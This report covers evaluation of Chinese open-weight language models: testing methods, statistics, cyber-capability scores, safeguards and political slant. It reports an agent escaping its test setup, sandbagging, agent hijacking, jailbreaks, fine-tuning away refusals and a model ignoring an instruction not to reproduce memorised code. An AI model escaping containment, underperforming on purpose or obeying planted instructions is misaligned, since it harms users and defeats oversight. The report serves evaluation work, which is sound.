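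Developers often round only some of a model's weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 GiB in 16 bits and 28.8 GiB in 8 bits. The 8-bit version is somewhat more than half the size of the 16-bit one, presumably because some parts stayed at the higher precision. The developers of K2-Horizon rounded only the experts, because rounding the other layers would have saved just 6 GiB more and reduced accuracy.

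A loss of 1 to 3% matters because the gap between two competing models may be no larger. The Llama results also show little about how rounding affects a newer model during a hacking attempt with a hundred steps. A test report should therefore state the precision. If the JRC tests a 4-bit version and a European cloud company sells the 8-bit one, the JRC's result may not quite hold for the company's customers.

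### Cutting the machine off

An agent that can type commands may well try to reach the internet. Testers usually run its commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, with no internet access. This precaution applies to non-Chinese models too. Stanciuc notes that an OpenAI agent broke out of its test setup and hacked Hugging Face in July.

Isolation can spoil the results, though. In the joint exercise, an automated scan of one set of tasks found internet-access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. A task counted as hard if the agents usually failed it, so some tasks may have counted as hard only because the agents could not download what they needed. Both models failed one task in all ten attempts. In the transcript, an agent tried to fetch a file from a website that the virtual machine could not find,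 although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser.

The instructions for another task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around these faults, so the faults may have made the two models look weaker than they were.

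Before the test, someone copies every file and program the tasks require into the sealed network, then solves each task there once to make sure it can be done.

### Choosing the tasks

The JRC review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, is most useful at this step. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues went through about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints about benchmarks into nine groups. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the review isn't the Commission's official position.

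One complaint is contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. The review recounts a check of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, probably because it had memorised the earlier answers.

Another study in the review found that only 9 of 30 models came with information about overlap between their training data and the test questions. Outsiders cannot check most open-weight models for this overlap because the training data is secret. The best defence is to use private questions, which stay on the tester's own computers when the model is downloaded. A tester who sends them to a closed model's servers reveals them to the developer, who may then train the next model on them, even if only by accident.

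A test can also measure the wrong thing. In one example in the review, a model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Hacking tests have the same weakness when they reuse puzzles from public competitions, because a model may remember a published solution without being able to break into anything new.

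The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the joint exercise varied. The testers used two collections of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a secret piece of text hidden in a computer system. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder ones. In one series of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F.

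Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances policymakers want. They suggest also using methods such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a plain-language summary of the review, recommends tests that have clearly defined tasks, cover real-world abilities, and count errors as well as successes.

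The JRC also commissioned outside studies on how to choose tests under the AI Act. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, want a group of experts from several fields to oversee the choice and update the approach every six months. That interval is not too short, because Chinese developers replace their models quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the series, proposes using tests of ability and tests of safety together. According to the JRC review, scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can pass off a more capable model as a safer one. This is a reason to interpret the two kinds of results separately.

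### Tools, budgets and the question of how much is enough

The agents in the joint exercise could run Linux commands and Python programs. They had ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most about 3 billion tokens per model across 119 tasks. A machine processing 5,000 tokens a second would need about a week to get through that many. The testers then changed one setting after another and ran the tasks again.

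Model E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it solved hardly any more tasks when the testers doubled the limit to 5 million. It often got stuck, restating nearly the same plan from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts. Model F tended to give up instead, in about 40% of its failures. Neither model gained much beyond the first million tokens.

Seah and colleagues recommend finding that point beforehand with a comparable model and setting the limit safely above it. They warn that more capable models may make better use of a high limit. A limit that was more than enough for two open models in 2025 could therefore be much too low for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would then look less dangerous than it is.

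Without the Python tool, both models started Python from the command line instead, and their success rates dropped only slightly. But their token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so under a tight token budget, removing the tool would have lowered their success rates much more. The two models also responded differently to changes in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The exercise therefore recommends trying several settings for each model on a few tasks before the main test.

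All this costs time and computing power, and someone has to decide when to stop. Staff of the AI Office and the JRC addressed the question in the journal Science in February. As the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains, they borrowed the three steps of the proportionality test in EU law:

1. Does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. Is there a less burdensome one that would provide about as much?
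3. Is the information worth the burden?

In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Five attempts would have taken half as much computing as ten and estimated the average nearly as well.

### What a score is worth

Suppose that a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual formula for the size of this chance variation, the standard error, gives

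*√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069*

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

If a second model scores 55% on a test of the same size, the margin for the difference is about 19 points. This is larger than the margin for either score alone because both scores are uncertain, so a gap of 5 points is very weak evidence that one model is better. Each model would have to do about 750 tasks before the margin shrank to 5 points.

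Giving both models the same tasks helps, because the tester can then ignore the tasks that both solved or both failed. But if one model solves 30 tasks and the other solves all but three of those, this is still weak evidence that the first is better. If the models were equally good, three differing results would all favour the same model one time in four by chance.

Repeated attempts raise a different question, namely what counts as success. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

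*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

The model's success rate on the same task is therefore 10% or about 65%, depending on how many attempts it gets. The higher rate matters for a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed. But a hospital that wants the model to repair its software without supervision is more concerned with the 10%, because each bad repair can do damage.

Testers can't tell from an average alone which case applies. A model that always solves 5 of 50 tasks and never solves the others also succeeds in 10% of its attempts, but after ten attempts it has still solved only 10% of the tasks. So testers should publish the results for each task. In the joint exercise, Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so with 45. The verdict on about half of the tasks could therefore depend on the number of attempts.

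Repeats also cannot replace a larger set of tasks. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each produce 500 results, but putting 500 into the formula gives a margin of only 4 points, which is too narrow because attempts at the same task tend to give similar results. Seah and colleagues found that their margins remained wide even with ten attempts, and they want every evaluation to report its margins and number of samples, which many don't. One study in the JRC review found that at most ten of 24 leading benchmarks repeated their runs or reported whether differences were statistically significant.

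### Marking the answers

A program can mark a capture-the-flag task by checking whether the agent submitted the right text. Judging whether an agent handled somebody's bank details responsibly is much harder, and testers often leave it to another language model because that is quick and cheap. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the part of the exercise on fraud and leaked information, the two models used as judges disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Human marking doesn't settle every case either. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, point out that it can differ from automated marking because people see a task and its context differently.

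A simple pass mark can also hide why an agent passed. Canadian testers found that one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. They suspect that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and they expect such models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. EU testers could see the same effect in Estonian or Maltese. It helps to record whether a model refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

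### Comparing a downloaded model with a rented one

A fair comparison between a downloaded model and one on its developer's servers requires the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and marking for both. Settings can differ, because a single temperature, for example, would favour whichever model works best at it. The tester should look for a good setting for each model and spend equal effort on each search. The same token limit allows only roughly the same amount of text, because developers split text into tokens differently.

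A downloaded model also runs without the filters and hidden instructions that a developer can add to a closed model. It has only the refusals it learned in training. So if a closed model refuses to attack a simulated network and the Chinese model goes ahead, the Chinese model isn't necessarily better at hacking.

Testers can repeat a few early tasks at the end and check whether the results agree, in case the developer changes the closed model during the test.

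### What the weights allow

A tester that runs the model on its own computers can see the probability of every possible next token, as well as the text output. Suppose two models refuse the same dangerous request, but the probability of beginning with a refusal was 99.9% for the first and 55% for the second. Their answers look alike, but the second model will probably comply if someone asks a few more times.

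The tester can also look at the numbers the model computes while it runs. A typical experiment starts with a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests. The software records these numbers at some layer for each request, and the tester trains a small program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new requests, the model has some internal trace of the difference. To find out whether the model uses that trace, the tester changes the numbers during a run and checks whether the model starts or stops refusing. Only the developer can normally do this with a closed model. Eriksson and colleagues cite the lack of such access as one reason developers can get away with gaming benchmarks.

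A tester who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The tester can train it on a small number of harmful requests with compliant answers, then run the safety tests again to see how well the safeguards still work. For an open-weight model, this is arguably more realistic than testing the unmodified version, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can do the same.

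Fine-tuning may also expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In a 2024 study described in the JRC review, researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities. If a model's score rises sharply after training on a few worked examples, it probably had the ability all along. If the score doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since the tester may have picked the wrong examples. Testers face the same difficulty when they look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

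Full fine-tuning of a very large model takes a lot of memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software has to store each weight's correction and several running totals. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16,000 GB, the memory of 114 of the processors in the calculation above. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which reduces the hardware to an amount a research centre can afford.

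*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A ministry that trains a Chinese model on its own files should therefore test the model again afterwards, whatever the JRC found about the original.

### What a local test leaves open

A tester can record all the traffic that leaves the machine to confirm that no prompts reach the developer. But local testing cannot reveal the full list of texts used in training. A tester can show that a model has memorized a particular document, but not that the developer excluded all other texts that might cause concern.

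The results also apply only to the weights that were tested. A test of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash that began in September was out of date after the October update. Modified copies are an even larger problem. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and many such models are adaptations of others. A buyer can use a checksum to find out whether a copy differs from the one the JRC tested, but not whether the difference matters. The JRC has published an outside study of this problem, which proposes using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

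A local test cannot show how the developer's own app or website behaves, because the company may run a different version of the model there, add hidden instructions or filter the answers.

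## How capable are the models at cyber tasks, and do their safeguards hold?

ENISA and the JRC have published no results, but other testers have. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI) publishes them most regularly. It is part of NIST, the US Department of Commerce's standards agency. CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. In the announcement of the first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI works with published weights, so any laboratory with enough chips can repeat most of its tests.

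### Scores on hacking tests

CAISI began in September 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and with Anthropic's Opus 4. In December CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). As the models improved, CAISI moved to harder tests:

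- Cybench is the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that the joint exercise also used.
- CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult tasks of the same kind, from a training platform at Arizona State University.
- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

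| Chinese model | Test | Score | Best American model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cybench | 16.7% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Cybench | 35.5% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | GPT-5.5, 70.5% |
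| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |

DeepSeek more than doubled its Cybench score within seven months, yet V3.1 still finished 33.5 points behind GPT-5. OpenAI's gpt-oss, also open-weight, scored 49.5% and beat Anthropic's closed Opus 4 at 46.9%, so open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's lag. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test built on publicly catalogued flaws, well above V3.1 (36.7%) and gpt-oss (42.2%). CAISI called Kimi's progress modest, which seems right for Cybench but slightly understates the CVE-Bench result.

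The 32% for V4 Pro is less certain than the other figures because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. Scores from different testers cannot be compared either, since the better open model in the joint exercise scored only 10.5% on Cybench.

For the 2026 ability tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards (the filters around the model) off to measure their full abilities. The public gets those models with the filters on, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the version CAISI tested. The practical gap for an attacker without special access is therefore smaller than the one in the table.

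### From scores to months

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro did noticeably worse on those two than the closed models it had matched on the tests DeepSeek chose.

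The estimate in months rests on a method from school testing. CAISI assigns every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))*

A program then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. V4 Pro's ability was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1260, so on a task with difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

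The formula describes each model with a single number. This works badly for a model that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else, so CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks in its GLM-5.2 report. On that scale, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar result from the institute's own tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. Each model had five attempts per task. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the set may be a poor measure of the most dangerous skills.

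UK AISI also has a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The institute treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot stay on track through a long task. Overall, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

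The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, but the extra attempts would help only if V4 Pro sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

In the same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, before its weights were released. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran its own code on the target, which the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws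 on average.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint evaluation and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Some small difference in setup probably caused the discrepancy, so a gap of two or three points between models means very little.

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The test range has no defenders, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path its builders deliberately included. A bank with a competent security team would be a much harder target.

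### GLM-5.3

Most of the testing since the summer has concerned Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, which the company announced on 14 August. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to later rounds of training on the same base model. It also says that cyber ability grew faster than the developers had expected and more than doubled on exploitation tests.

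Japan's AI Safety Institute has since found the same. In its evaluation of 30 October, GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling GLM-5.2's 21.4% on ExploitBench would give about 43%, slightly above the 40.7% CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview's 57.2%. This is only a rough estimate, since a model that doubles its score on one test may not double it on another.

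Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the model as close to Mythos but not equal to it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for restricting access to such models, so the finding suits its interests. But CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its 17 September assessment. The lag is somewhat longer on Epoch AI's broader cyber index than in the comparison with Mythos. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

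The security company Irregular, which has a commercial interest in the subject, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks modelled partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model completed three of them at least once. It moved between machines, built alternative connections and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted. The reported result doesn't show whether the model completes these attacks every time or only once in twenty attempts, which would be very different threats.

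Irregular also found that a model can pass flaw-finding tests partly from memory. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot the altered line without understanding why it is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the model's weights. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem probably inflates scores for both open-weight and closed models.

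Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answer. A test that marks only the answer would count this as a success. For a hospital that wants to give an agent limited permissions on its network, a tendency to ignore restrictions arguably matters more than a few points' difference on a hacking test.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

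In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's work. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

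CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, in which the user tricks the model. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A ministry choosing a model for its own staff should look at the hijacking results first, because hijacking endangers the organisation that runs the agent, while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people.

One objection to this evaluation is that CAISI warned that DeepSeek's shortcomings might put developers, consumers and US national security at risk without mentioning that users can run the models on their own computers, where no data reaches the company. The objection is fair as a point about data protection. It does not affect the test results, because CAISI itself ran downloaded weights and not DeepSeek's online service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*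 pointed out. An agent that obeys a malicious email will also obey it on a ministry's own server. The ministry can add its own filters and limit what the agent may access, but CAISI's figures do not show how much that would help.

A few months earlier, in February 2025, the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI governance services, tested two distilled DeepSeek models. These are small models from Meta and Alibaba that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers. LatticeFlow used COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks it had developed with ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, meant to turn the principles of the AI Act into measurements. Its cybersecurity category measures resistance to manipulation, not hacking skill. The two models came last in the comparison in this category and were easier to hijack than the originals, so DeepSeek's extra training seems to have weakened the protection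 that Meta and Alibaba had built in. The result is much weaker evidence about R1 itself, a far larger model with a different design.

By July 2026, resistance to hijacking had improved for at least one Chinese developer. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

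GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated criminal purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working exploits with no mention of a crime. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

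The other tests show the same gap in refusals between crude requests and practical work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only an occasional task in UK AISI's set, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Some of this compliance is deliberate and reasonable, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. But an attacker can make the same request without mentioning a criminal purpose.

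Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards on. The comparison comes from the maker of Claude, and is between a complete commercial service and a model that people can run without such a service. It is arguably the right way to judge what an attacker can get, but not which company trains its models to refuse more carefully.

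### Why safeguards on downloaded weights are weaker

On a hosted service, the model's trained refusals are only one layer of protection. The company can also screen requests and answers with separate programs, look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity, ban users, and fix a newly found weakness for all users the same day. These additional measures depend on the model running on the company's computers.

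Zhipu described several such layers for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, they included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to add screening or monitoring, and a criminal won't add either.

Refusal training is also easy to undo. A model acquires most of its knowledge before this training, which mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in the weights. An attacker can therefore weaken the refusals with further training, without having to train the model on hacking. UK AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible for somebody who has the weights, and CAISI says much the same in its GLM-5.2 report. CAISI's refusal results cover misuse through prompts alone, so misusing the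 model is at least as easy as they suggest. Since nobody monitors a private copy, the developer would probably never hear of the misuse.

These problems are not specific to Chinese models. Mistral's Large 4, Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss are equally exposed to alteration once someone downloads them, however carefully their developers trained them. Picking a European model for safety reasons does not protect an organisation from criminals who alter that model.

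Safeguards on hosted models also fail. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

Zhipu responds that restricting access also does harm, because small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong defensive tools. It adds that a few companies should not decide who gets them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and disagree with Zhipu mostly about timing. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had an equally good model. But with a lag of four to seven months, the head start is short,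 and a small hospital that isn't a partner doesn't benefit from it.

### Moonshot's attempt to leave the knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might do better not to teach the model the dangerous material. Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) described the decision as coming amid growing fears of automated attacks.

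The model had gained 57.5 points over its predecessor, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about 17%. That percentage slightly understates the effect, because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If we convert the three scores to a scale like CAISI's, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, the gain is about 515 points and the loss about 140, or 27%. Either way, the released model kept roughly three quarters or more of the improvement.

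The most likely reason so much skill remained is that most of it never came from the material Moonshot removed. An agent that can work out why a large program crashes, write code to reproduce the fault and keep trying for hours already has much of what it needs to write an exploit. Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3 fits this, since the model's cyber ability exceeded the developers' expectations as they scaled up training after the base model. A filter can remove texts about attacks, but it can't remove general programming skill without ruining the product.

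The case is a weak test of filtering in general, though. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model is Kimi K3's base with much more of the later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later stage, the model kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks. Filtering from the start of training might cause a larger drop, particularly in a subject like biology, where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with everyday skills.

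The figures are also Moonshot's own, and nobody could check them before the weights came out on 4 November. The reduction may not last, because anyone with the weights could train the model on the missing material, much of which is presumably public. The filtering would be a real obstacle for most criminals if undoing it took months of work and a large computing cluster, but it would achieve very little if a small amount of training brought the score back to 90%. The JRC could test this on its own machines, and no one appears to have published such a test yet.

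Moonshot still deserves some credit for measuring the problem and giving up part of a score it could have advertised. But 81% is far above the previous model's score, so people who download K3.1 Pro get a model that is much better at hacking than the one UK AISI and CAISI tested in July.

### How long the results stay valid

Testers with quite different interests agree on the main points. CAISI has a political mandate, Anthropic sells a rival product, and neither is true of UK AISI, yet none of them found a Chinese open-weight model that was better at hacking than the best closed models. They estimate that the Chinese models lag by about four to eight months, and the estimates differ largely because the testers chose different tasks. They also found that the 2026 models hardly ever refuse technical attack work when nobody mentions a crime.

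Measurements of ability go out of date fastest. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base, but its exploit scores were more than twice as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after Kimi K3 and scored 81%, up from 33%. An old ability score is therefore best treated as a minimum for the developer's current model, unless the developer has deliberately held the skill back. UK AISI also warns against projecting open models' lag forward, because it measured that lag before any open model had matched the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

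Results on hijacking and refusals can improve or worsen from one version to the next, and they apply only to the model tested. The 94% jailbreak figure comes from a May 2025 DeepSeek model, so it shouldn't be used to judge GLM-5.2. It is also weak evidence about DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which needs its own test. GLM-5.3 was the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work, so V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro still seem to lack a published CAISI evaluation. Safeguards can be removed from any version by someone who has the weights.

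The age of the models therefore matters a great deal for the EU's tests. If ENISA spent the summer testing GLM-5.2, it measured a model with less than half the exploit-writing ability of the one anybody could download by September.

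## Do the models repeat Chinese state positions or contain hidden faults?

A model can also cause problems for people who use it with honest intentions. It may give slanted answers about China, write insecure code, or contain a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. The evidence is strong for slanted answers and mixed for insecure code. Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a major Chinese developer.

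### Slanted answers

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The paperwork includes at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 study by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the study. Most of the models that China exports are registered models or adapted versions of them, so their weights still reflect the political training.

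Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, both Chinese originals and models that foreign developers had built on them. They asked about Taiwan, Tibet, religious freedom, China's reputation and Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. They used languages including English, Chinese, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Hindi. No company's models were completely free of official messaging. Sometimes this was a short, slogan-like statement of the government's position. Often it was subtler, such as a normal-looking answer that confined all criticism to one heading between two of Beijing's rebuttals.

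The answers varied by language in ways that are hard to predict. In English, Alibaba's Qwen3 aggressively defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't report what share of answers were slanted. The researchers asked a question three times only if the first answer left reasonable doubt.

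One of their results has probably received more weight than it deserves. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reported that Qwen had instructions to focus on China's achievements and avoid negative statements. The researchers got this list by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves. Their text referred to training on what to say about China and stopped at the first item of a numbered list. A model will complete such a list whether or not it ever had such instructions. The comparison with other countries is better evidence, because Qwen planned a neutral answer about them instead of a positive one.

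For actual shares, the best recent source is a series of tests by the French writer Tristan Mendès France. Mendès France (2026), in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 1*, collected almost 7,900 answers in ten languages and counted how often each model repeated Beijing's line or refused to answer:

| Model family | All answers | Twenty most sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 61% | 67% |
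| Qwen | 32% | 43% |
| Kimi | 23% | 32% |
| GLM | 9% | 14% |

He chose topics that are sensitive in Beijing, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They also depend a lot on the exact questions and version, so the 9% is weak evidence that GLM is neutral. When he later tested GLM through Mistral, which offers it alongside its own models, the share was 47% in English and 64% in Chinese. The China Media Project also put a few sensitive questions to the older GLM-4.7, which consistently failed to answer them (Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*).

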